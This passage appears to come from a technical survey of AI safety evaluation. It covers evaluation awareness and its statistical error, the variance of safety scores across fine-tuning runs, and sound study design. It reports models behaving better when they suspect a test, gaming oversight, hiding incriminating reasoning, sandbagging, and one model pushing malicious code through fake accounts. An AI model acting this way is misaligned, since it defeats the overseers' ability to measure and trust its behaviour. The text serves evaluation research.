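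Another experiment changed a model's internal activity instead of its text. Anthropic found features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that became more prominent during alignment training, some of them associated with fake or suspicious content. When it suppressed some of these features, the model mentioned evaluation less often and misbehaved more. Hobbhahn considers this consistent with awareness having a causal effect on behaviour but says that questions about causality remain.

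Before fine-tuning, the researchers removed runs that mentioned evaluation from the training data, but mentions still increased during training. Evaluation awareness also grew without any safety training. In a separate OpenAI reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, mentions of evaluation rose from 2.0% of samples at an early checkpoint to 20.6% at a later one. Apollo measured evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5 at 54% on its strictest definition and 80% on the next strictest.

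These figures allow a rough estimate of the error. If awareness lowered failures by 11 points, as in the first o3 experiment, and the model never suspected a test in deployment, an awareness rate of 20.6% would make the evaluation 2.3 points too favourable. At 54%, the error would be 5.9 points. But the 11 points come from one model and a particular set of scenarios, and nobody has measured how often these models suspect a test in deployment. The estimate shows how large the error could be, but it is too rough to adjust a safety score.

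### Knowledge of how evaluations are designed

Models could also learn what tests look like from ordinary text about AI research. *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer*, a 2026 preprint by Deckenbach, Puerto and colleagues in Tübingen, tests whether this knowledge changes safety scores. They generated about 106 million tokens of documents describing seven typical features of evaluations, including ethical dilemmas, conflicting goals, unusual access to information and placeholder text. They then trained three open models to predict this text.

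As controls for Qwen and GLM, they trained copies of each model on random web pages. The control for Nemotron was a version from earlier research, trained on different synthetic documents. In the table, AgentHarm and StrongREJECT measure refusals of harmful requests, and the agentic misalignment column gives the rate of harmful actions.

| Model and training | AgentHarm refusals | StrongREJECT refusals | Agentic misalignment |
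|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, no extra training | 9.7% | 38.3% | 39.7% |
| Nemotron, evaluation documents | 30.7% | 55.9% | 2.8% |
| Nemotron, other synthetic documents | 16.5% | 18.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen, no extra training | 8.0% | 24.0% | 37.0% |
| Qwen, evaluation documents | 22.7% | 33.9% | 8.8% |
| Qwen, random web pages | 5.1% | 10.5% | 41.7% |
| GLM, no extra training | 50.0% | 95.5% | 18.7% |
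| GLM, evaluation documents | 43.4% | 85.8% | 8.3% |
| GLM, random web pages | 44.9% | 95.2% | 8.0% |

Nemotron and Qwen improved on all three benchmarks, and the controls did not show comparable gains. GLM, however, refused fewer harmful requests on two benchmarks after receiving documents about evaluations, and random web pages reduced its harmful actions just as much.

The improvement appeared even when the models did not mention a test. Deckenbach and colleagues used a language model to select responses that showed no sign of test awareness, after checking that its labels agreed with a human's 87% of the time. On these responses, the refusal rate was still higher by an average of 8.9 points for Nemotron and 9.1 for Qwen. Searching a model's output for remarks about evaluation would therefore miss this effect.

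Withholding test items would not prevent it either, because the documents described how evaluations work in general rather than particular items. A developer could write new prompts and keep them secret, and the model could still treat them as a test. Deckenbach and colleagues recommend also withholding descriptions of the evaluation method, removing such material from pretraining data where possible, and making tests more like real use.

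Whether the higher scores are misleading is less clear. Documents about harmful requests and ethical dilemmas may also teach a model how it ought to behave, much as Anthropic's documents about its constitution reduced blackmail. One of the benchmarks has hypothetical and realistic versions, which give a partial check. Nemotron's refusals rose by 8.5 points on the hypothetical version and 0.5 on the realistic one, as expected if it had mainly learned to recognise tests. Qwen's rose by 15 points on both, which looks more like a general change in behaviour. Nemotron also refused more harmless requests, up from 4.5% to 12.2% on a set of difficult cases, so some of its improvement may be general caution. A direct test would compare the trained and untrained copies on requests from real use.

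### When awareness does not improve behaviour

A model can recognise a test without acting on that recognition. In the anti-scheming study, models sometimes took the covert action even after correctly guessing the scenario's purpose. They also often guessed the purpose wrongly, and a model that misunderstands a test may not know which answer would look good.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence on behaviour as mixed. It cites an experiment by Aranguri and Bloom in which evaluation awareness caused Kimi K2.5 to refuse more often on a safety benchmark. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a more irregular pattern in 37 open models. Of these, 24 could distinguish tests from other prompts better than chance, though the best had an AUC of only 0.714. Changing how prompts were framed had a significant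 effect in 21 of 140 comparisons on a benchmark of harmful requests. About seven would be expected by chance if the researchers used the usual 5% threshold without correcting for the number of comparisons.

The effect can also reverse. Nayan and colleagues found that outright refusals fell by 5.8 points when they presented requests as hypothetical, and in some comparisons compliance rose by up to 30 points. A model may treat a hypothetical request as harmless, or as a test of what it can do. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) similarly distinguishes between kinds of awareness, and reports that reasoning about a test of capabilities predicts compliance. In the formula above, v can therefore be higher than u. It would be a mistake to correct every score downwards, because an evaluation can make a model look less safe than it is.

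In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its developer. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the attack rate did not fall. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were in a test, which makes it hard to tell whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the difference. Anthropic and the institute disagree about this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

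### Awareness in recent system cards

Developers now report evaluation awareness more often, but the figures are hard to interpret. According to the news site Forkast, Apollo found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned an alignment evaluation in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have mentioned them less often. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* notes that Anthropic accidentally put training pressure on the written reasoning of Mythos and Opus 4.7, which may have taught them to leave out thoughts that would look bad.

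OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tracks a broader behaviour called metagaming, in which a model reasons about how a system will grade, reward or monitor it. Metagaming includes oversight gaming, in which the model acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. Measuring oversight gaming is closer to what a safety tester needs than counting remarks about tests, but it still relies on the model's written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra controls its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to write down incriminating thoughts. OpenAI also states that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) discusses the system card for Astra's successor, which showed even more signs of recognising evaluations.

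Anthropic looks for evaluation awareness in a model's internal activity as well as in its text. For each transcript of its automated audit, an investigator model examines this activity with interpretability tools, and a judge model scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means awareness appears to have influenced a concrete choice. The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) compares the published results in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

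As cheema points out, the system card gives little or no estimate of how much awareness improved or worsened the model's behaviour. A reader who has an estimate of a but not of u − v cannot tell how far to adjust the audit's results. Anthropic could estimate the difference by suppressing awareness in the same scenarios and reporting the failure rates with and without suppression, along with the rate from a control that suppresses unrelated features.

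### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Evaluation awareness also affects the broader case that a model is safe to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models is low, partly because severe misalignment would probably have shown up in Anthropic's alignment assessment. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

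METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July 2026. They based this view mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

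An argument from limited capabilities does not require the alignment tests to predict behaviour in deployment, but it weakens as models improve. METR describes its review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block publication or redact any part but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

### Tests built from real use

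A developer can reduce the difference between a and b by testing on material from deployment. Williams and colleagues developed their simulation of deployment partly because models can generally recognise ordinary evaluations as tests. They keep each real conversation unchanged until the new model replies, so the prompt contains no invented dilemma that might make the model suspect a test. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company now uses the method in its safety review before release, alongside targeted evaluations and deliberate attempts to provoke failures.

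OpenAI has extended the approach to agents by simulating GPT-6 Astra's work on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If a kind of failure never occurred in 54,000 independent tasks, the 95% upper bound on its rate would be about one in 18,000. That bound applies to deployment only if the model behaves as it would in real work and the monitor detects the failure. The first condition is harder to meet in agentic tasks because the simulation must imitate software tools and files as well as a user's words.

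Ordinary coding tasks also rarely give a model a chance to sabotage its successor or conceal its own sandbagging, which are among the situations the anti-scheming study was designed to test. If such a chance arises once in 100,000 tasks, a random sample of 54,000 has about a 58% chance of containing none. Developers therefore still have to construct scenarios to study these failures. They can check whether a model recognises the scenarios as tests by mixing them with real tasks and comparing its behaviour across versions of a scenario that differ only in how realistic they are.

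## Repeated fine-tuning runs: equal training fit, different safety

Optimism is the average gap over all the training sets a developer might have drawn. A developer usually has one training set and one fine-tuned model, and that model's gap may be well above or below the average even if nobody has made a mistake.

### The model in hand and the average model

In least-squares regression with normal noise and fixed inputs, an unusually low training error is no evidence that a model is better than others fitted the same way. *Cross-validation* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2021) uses the classical result that the residuals in this setting are independent of the fitted coefficients. Training error is computed from the residuals, and a model's error on new data depends only on its coefficients, so the two errors are independent.

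Bates and colleagues prove that, for least squares, cross-validation and Mallows' Cp estimate the average error of models fitted to many training sets, rather than the error of the one model the analyst will use. Both have this limitation because they depend only on the residuals. In the earlier example with 100 observations and 20 coefficients, the error on new Gaussian inputs averages 1.25σ², with a standard deviation of about 0.09σ² between training sets. The analyst cannot tell from either method whether a given model's error is above or below that average.

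A developer who wants to know how often one finished model fails can avoid this problem by testing that model on fresh prompts. But those tests do not show how a model from another run of the same training would behave. The developer needs to know that to compare two training methods, or to decide whether a gap is larger than usual for the method.

Least squares gives one answer for each training set, but the result of fine-tuning also depends on a random seed. The seed determines the order of the examples and the starting values of any new parameters, so two runs on identical data with different seeds produce different models. Testing adds more randomness, because a model usually samples its responses. The temperature setting controls how varied they are, and at zero the model always picks the most probable next word fragment.

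### How much safety scores vary

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of randomness. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two sets of 14,624 harmless instructions and answers, using five random seeds for each pairing of model and dataset. They saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data, and a further experiment on Llama brought the total to 150 checkpoints. An automated evaluator counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each checkpoint fulfilled.

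Fine-tuning on the original answers made both models less safe with every seed, but the size of the effect varied. In the most extreme case, Llama fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Random sampling of responses can account for some of this variation. For scores near 78% on a fixed set of 440 prompts, sampling would produce a standard deviation of at most 2 points, which implies an average range of at most 4.6 points among five models. The observed range was about twice that, but it was the widest of many, so it would be expected to exceed the average.

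These differences are large enough to change a conclusion. Llama was less safe on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, but the ranges for the five seeds overlapped. Fraser and colleagues point out that a researcher with only one run might have found the opposite. Even a single checkpoint scored differently when they repeated the test. In one pair of responses, the same model refused to write an insult about Asian students and then wrote a xenophobic one.

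The variation persists in larger models. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three runs of one fine-tuning configuration for a 35-billion-parameter model differed by up to 7.7 points in accuracy, more than the effect of any change the study made to the data or training recipe. But all three models did all their reasoning in Greek, the target language. A developer therefore has to measure the variation separately for each behaviour of interest.

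A fine-tuned model's measured safety can depend as much on the choice of test as on the fine-tuning run. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets, using four settings of low-rank adaptation for each. They tested the fine-tuned models on 1,840 unsafe prompts from four sources. For four of the datasets, they could also check the accuracy of the model's answers. The table gives the percentage of responses that Llama Guard 3, a guardrail model, classified as harmful. Each fine-tuned figure is for the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on its task.

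| Model | Before fine-tuning | School mathematics | Science reasoning | Multiple-choice science | Yes-or-no reading questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

The rate rose in 11 cases and fell in five. The two largest increases are probably misleading, because models that had learned to answer science questions with a single letter often answered the safety prompts the same way, and Llama Guard judged many of these meaningless responses unsafe. These models had lost the ability to hold a conversation, which is a different fault from helping with a harmful request. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting a measure of response coherence.

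In the same study, the choice of benchmark could also reverse the result. After training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than before on one set of unsafe prompts and less safe on another. The direction of change sometimes differed between Llama Guard and a second evaluator, which counted compliance rather than harm. For Llama-3.2-1B trained on general instructions, harmful responses became rarer between the first and fifth passes through the data, while compliance became more common. The study varied the training settings rather than the seed, so it does not show how much of each change would recur in a second run.

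### Differences that begin in pretraining

Repeating only the fine-tuning can understate the variation, because all the runs then start from the same pretrained model. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used 75 one-billion-parameter models that other researchers had pretrained on 25 versions of the training text, with three seeds for each version. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training with different seeds, which produced 150 models. Each of these answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

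The researchers then calculated how often each model failed to refuse each prompt, and correlated these rates between pairs of models, correcting for sampling noise. The average correlation was 0.984 for two models that shared a pretraining run, 0.811 for models from separate pretraining runs on the same text, and 0.779 if the text also differed. When the researchers repeated one pretraining run with its original seed, the correlation was still only 0.844, because of small differences in computation.

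Overall failure rates depended more on the pretraining text, which accounted for about 49% of the variance between models, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the safety-training seed. All three estimates have wide margins of error. Estimating the average failure rate for a pretraining text from a single model gave a standard error of 3.44 percentage points, and using three pretraining runs reduced this to 1.99. These figures are based on the automated judge's scores. The judge missed many refusals, and correcting for them roughly halved the average failure rate.

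An attack that works on one model may fail on another that had the same data and safety training. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs that differed only in the safety-training seed, but in only 27% of pairs from separate pretraining runs. Chang and colleagues only studied models with up to one billion parameters, so the figures for commercial models could be quite different.

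### Underspecification

Repeated runs differ on unfamiliar inputs partly because the training data do not determine how a model should handle those inputs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) made this idea prominent in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Those models may still behave very differently elsewhere.

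One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, the number of infections grows at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus the reciprocal of the average infectious period. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with a 10-day infectious period gives growth of 0.2 per day, as does a rate of 1.2 per day with a one-day period. Both fit the early case counts equally well, but the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once and the second with about 1.5%.

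The two epidemic models are different functions that happen to agree on the data collected so far. This differs from parameter redundancy in singular models such as y = abx, where all values of a and b with the same product give the same predictions, so it makes no difference which pair training finds. As in the epidemic case, a safety-tuned model could have learned either to refuse harmful requests or to refuse requests phrased like those in its training set. If both rules fit the training prompts equally well, we cannot tell from the training error which one the model learned.

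D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed. Accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. They also fine-tuned one pretrained classifier 30 times. The standard deviation was again 0.1 points on the ordinary test, but 1.9 points on images with altered contrast. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary test was at best a weak predictor of its accuracy on the distorted images.

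The spread between runs helps diagnose the cause of a shift gap. If every run has about the same large gap, the training data probably favour the wrong rule, and another run is unlikely to help. If some runs have a small gap and others a large one, training on the data can produce a good solution but does not do so reliably. More varied training examples might rule out the bad solutions, and testing on the new distribution might identify a good run.

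Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, found a much larger spread in small language models. They pretrained 278 copies on statements about the relative positions of 5,175 cities, without giving the cities' coordinates. They then fine-tuned each copy to calculate an angle from four cities, which in each example were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere.

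The final pretraining losses were within 5% of one another. After fine-tuning, the median model solved 89% of new problems of the familiar kind. On problems that mixed cities from the two groups, the models' accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Pretraining loss was a poor predictor of which models did best, as only two of the 15 best models were among the 27 with the lowest loss. For most models, changing the fine-tuning seed made much less difference than changing the pretraining seed.

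Another experiment suggests why the models' outputs were a poor guide. Yang and Park trained two poor models to imitate the outputs of a good one on ordinary pretraining text. The outputs became more alike, but accuracy on mixed problems did not improve. When they instead made the poor models copy the good one's internal representation, accuracy rose to 27% and 28%. The task is artificial and unrelated to safety, although a similar experiment also succeeded with two small general-purpose language models.

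*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides related evidence on refusals. It compares sets of harmless fine-tuning examples that a model initially refused about equally often. Training the model to answer some sets made it far more willing to help with harmful requests than training it to answer others. The researchers think the difference depends on whether the model can fit the examples using a superficial feature of the prompts, without changing how it refuses in general. They trained one model per condition, so only the largest differences are informative.

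Training loss can be a useful guide to behaviour outside the training domain. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* found that misalignment there mostly rose as the training loss fell, and that different learning schedules made little difference. A developer cannot know whether this holds for their own fine-tuning without repeating the training.

### A worked estimate

In an invented example, a developer tests one fine-tuned model on 500 training prompts, 500 fresh prompts from the same distribution and 500 prompts from a different distribution. The model fails on 5, 15 and 60 prompts respectively, the same rates as in the first example (T = 1%, H = 3% and D = 12%). The sampling gap is 2 percentage points and the shift gap is 9.

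Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formulas for independent prompts. A failure rate p measured on n prompts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.44 points for T, 0.76 for H and 1.45 for D. The standard error of a difference is the square root of the sum of the squares:

sampling gap: √(0.44² + 0.76²) ≈ 0.9 points

shift gap: √(0.76² + 1.45²) ≈ 1.6 points

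The 95% interval for the shift gap runs from about 6 to 12 points, so the gap is clearly above zero. The evidence for a sampling gap is much weaker, with a Wilson interval from 0.2 to 4.0 points. Both estimates use H, so their errors are linked. If the fresh prompts happened to be unusually hard, the sampling gap would look too large and the shift gap too small by the same amount.

**Related prompts.** Suppose each set consists of 50 templates with ten variations of each, and outcomes within a template have a correlation of 0.1. The variance is then 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large, and the standard errors rise to 1.2 and 2.3 points, so the sampling gap is no longer distinguishable from zero. The effect can be larger. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test.

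**Grader error.** If an automated grader catches a share s of true failures and wrongly flags a share f of safe responses, a true failure rate p appears as

measured rate = sp + f(1 − p)

The developer can solve this for p, which gives p = (measured rate − f)/(s − f). With s = 90% and f = 0.5% on all three sets, the corrected gaps are 2.2 and 10.1 points, close to the originals. But if the grader wrongly flags 4% of safe responses to the unfamiliar prompts, the true value of D is 9.3% and the shift gap is only 6.5 points. More than a third of the 10.1-point gap would then be due to the change in the grader's accuracy.

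*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating s and f from responses that people have also labelled, and including the uncertainty of those estimates in the final interval. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns against using one set of labels to correct the scores of two different models. In a test with biology questions, this produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. The same could happen when comparing two kinds of prompt, so the developer needs human labels for responses to each kind.

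Testing on more prompts will not remove the error that comes from the choice of judge. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) analysed 141 responses to prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark and found that this choice contributed 43.8% of the variance in the average score. In the paper's safety and political examples, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than standard errors that accounted for such choices. Using three judges and three wordings of the grading instructions would roughly halve the error in the safety example, at nine times the cost.

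**Differences between runs.** None of these calculations shows what another training run would give. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) makes this point about the common practice of resampling the test prompts to obtain an interval. Resampling keeps the trained model fixed, so the paper adds a separate term for variation between runs. Suppose the developer repeats the fine-tuning with five seeds and tests every model on the same prompts:

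| Run | T | H | D | Sampling gap | Shift gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 2.0% | 8.4% | 1.4 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 0.4% | 2.6% | 11.0% | 2.2 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.8% | 9.6% | 1.8 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 1.2% | 3.2% | 13.8% | 2.0 | 10.6 |
| 5 | 1.8% | 4.4% | 17.2% | 2.6 | 12.8 |
| Average | 1.0% | 3.0% | 12.0% | 2.0 | 9.0 |

The developer should calculate each gap within a run and then average the gaps. A run that fails more often on one set tends to fail more often on the others, and subtracting within the run removes much of this shared variation. The sampling gap was between 1.4 and 2.6 points in every run, but taking T from run 5 and H from run 1 would give 0.2 points, and taking T from run 2 and H from run 5 would give 4.0. With complete data, subtracting the average failure rates gives the same average gaps of 2.0 and 9.0 points, but it hides how much the gaps vary between runs.

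The standard deviation between runs is 0.4 points for the sampling gap and 2.7 for the shift gap. Adding this to the uncertainty from related prompts gives approximate standard errors for the training method as a whole:

| What the calculation includes | Sampling gap | Shift gap |
|---|---|---|
| One model, independent prompts | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| One model, ten prompts per template | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| One run used to represent the method | 1.3 | 3.5 |
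| Average of five runs | 1.2 | 2.6 |

More runs would hardly improve the estimate of the sampling gap. Most of its uncertainty comes from the prompts, so the developer would gain more from writing extra templates. Going from one run to five is well worthwhile for the shift gap. If the developer only wants to know about one model that is about to be released, the second row applies, because differences between runs then don't count as error.

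Optimism is an average over training sets as well as seeds, so five seeds with the same training data are not enough to estimate it properly. The developer would also need to draw a new training set for each run, for example by choosing a different random half of the available templates.

### Designing a study of the gap

A developer who wanted to measure these gaps reliably could proceed as follows.

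1. Split the prompts by source before any training. All the variations of a template should go into the same set. For the shift gap, the developer should leave out whole datasets or groups of writers, as Fomin did with activation probes.

2. Keep one set unused until the end. To avoid selection bias, the developer should choose between versions with a separate validation set, then report the results of every run on the unused set, not just the best one.

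3. Match the difficulty of the sets. One way is to write each harmful request in both a familiar and an unfamiliar form, so that the topic and the seriousness of the harm stay the same. Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. If the outcomes for the two forms had a correlation of 0.3, the standard error of the shift gap for one model and independent pairs would fall from 1.6 points to 1.4. As in a matched comparison of guardrails, the study also needs independent raters to check the matching, and harmless requests on the same topics.

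4. Repeat the training often enough to detect the difference that matters. With the spread in the example, comparing two training methods whose shift gaps differ by 3 points would take about 13 runs of each for 80% power, even with unlimited prompts. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reached similar figures for accuracy, with about 11 runs per method for a difference of 6.3 points and 40 for one of 3.2. That is affordable for a small model but not for a large one, so a laboratory may have to estimate the variation on smaller models and assume that it carries over. A claim about the pretraining data would require several pretraining runs as well.

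5. State the expected gap, and the margin around it, before scoring the unused set. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes its margins in advance and first compares two samples of responses from the same model, where the true difference is zero. If that comparison finds a difference, the measurement itself is faulty. The expected gap can come from earlier runs of the same method. If those runs suggested a sampling gap of 2 points, and a single new run had a standard error of 1.3, only a gap above about 4.5 points would be good evidence that the new model was unusually overfitted.
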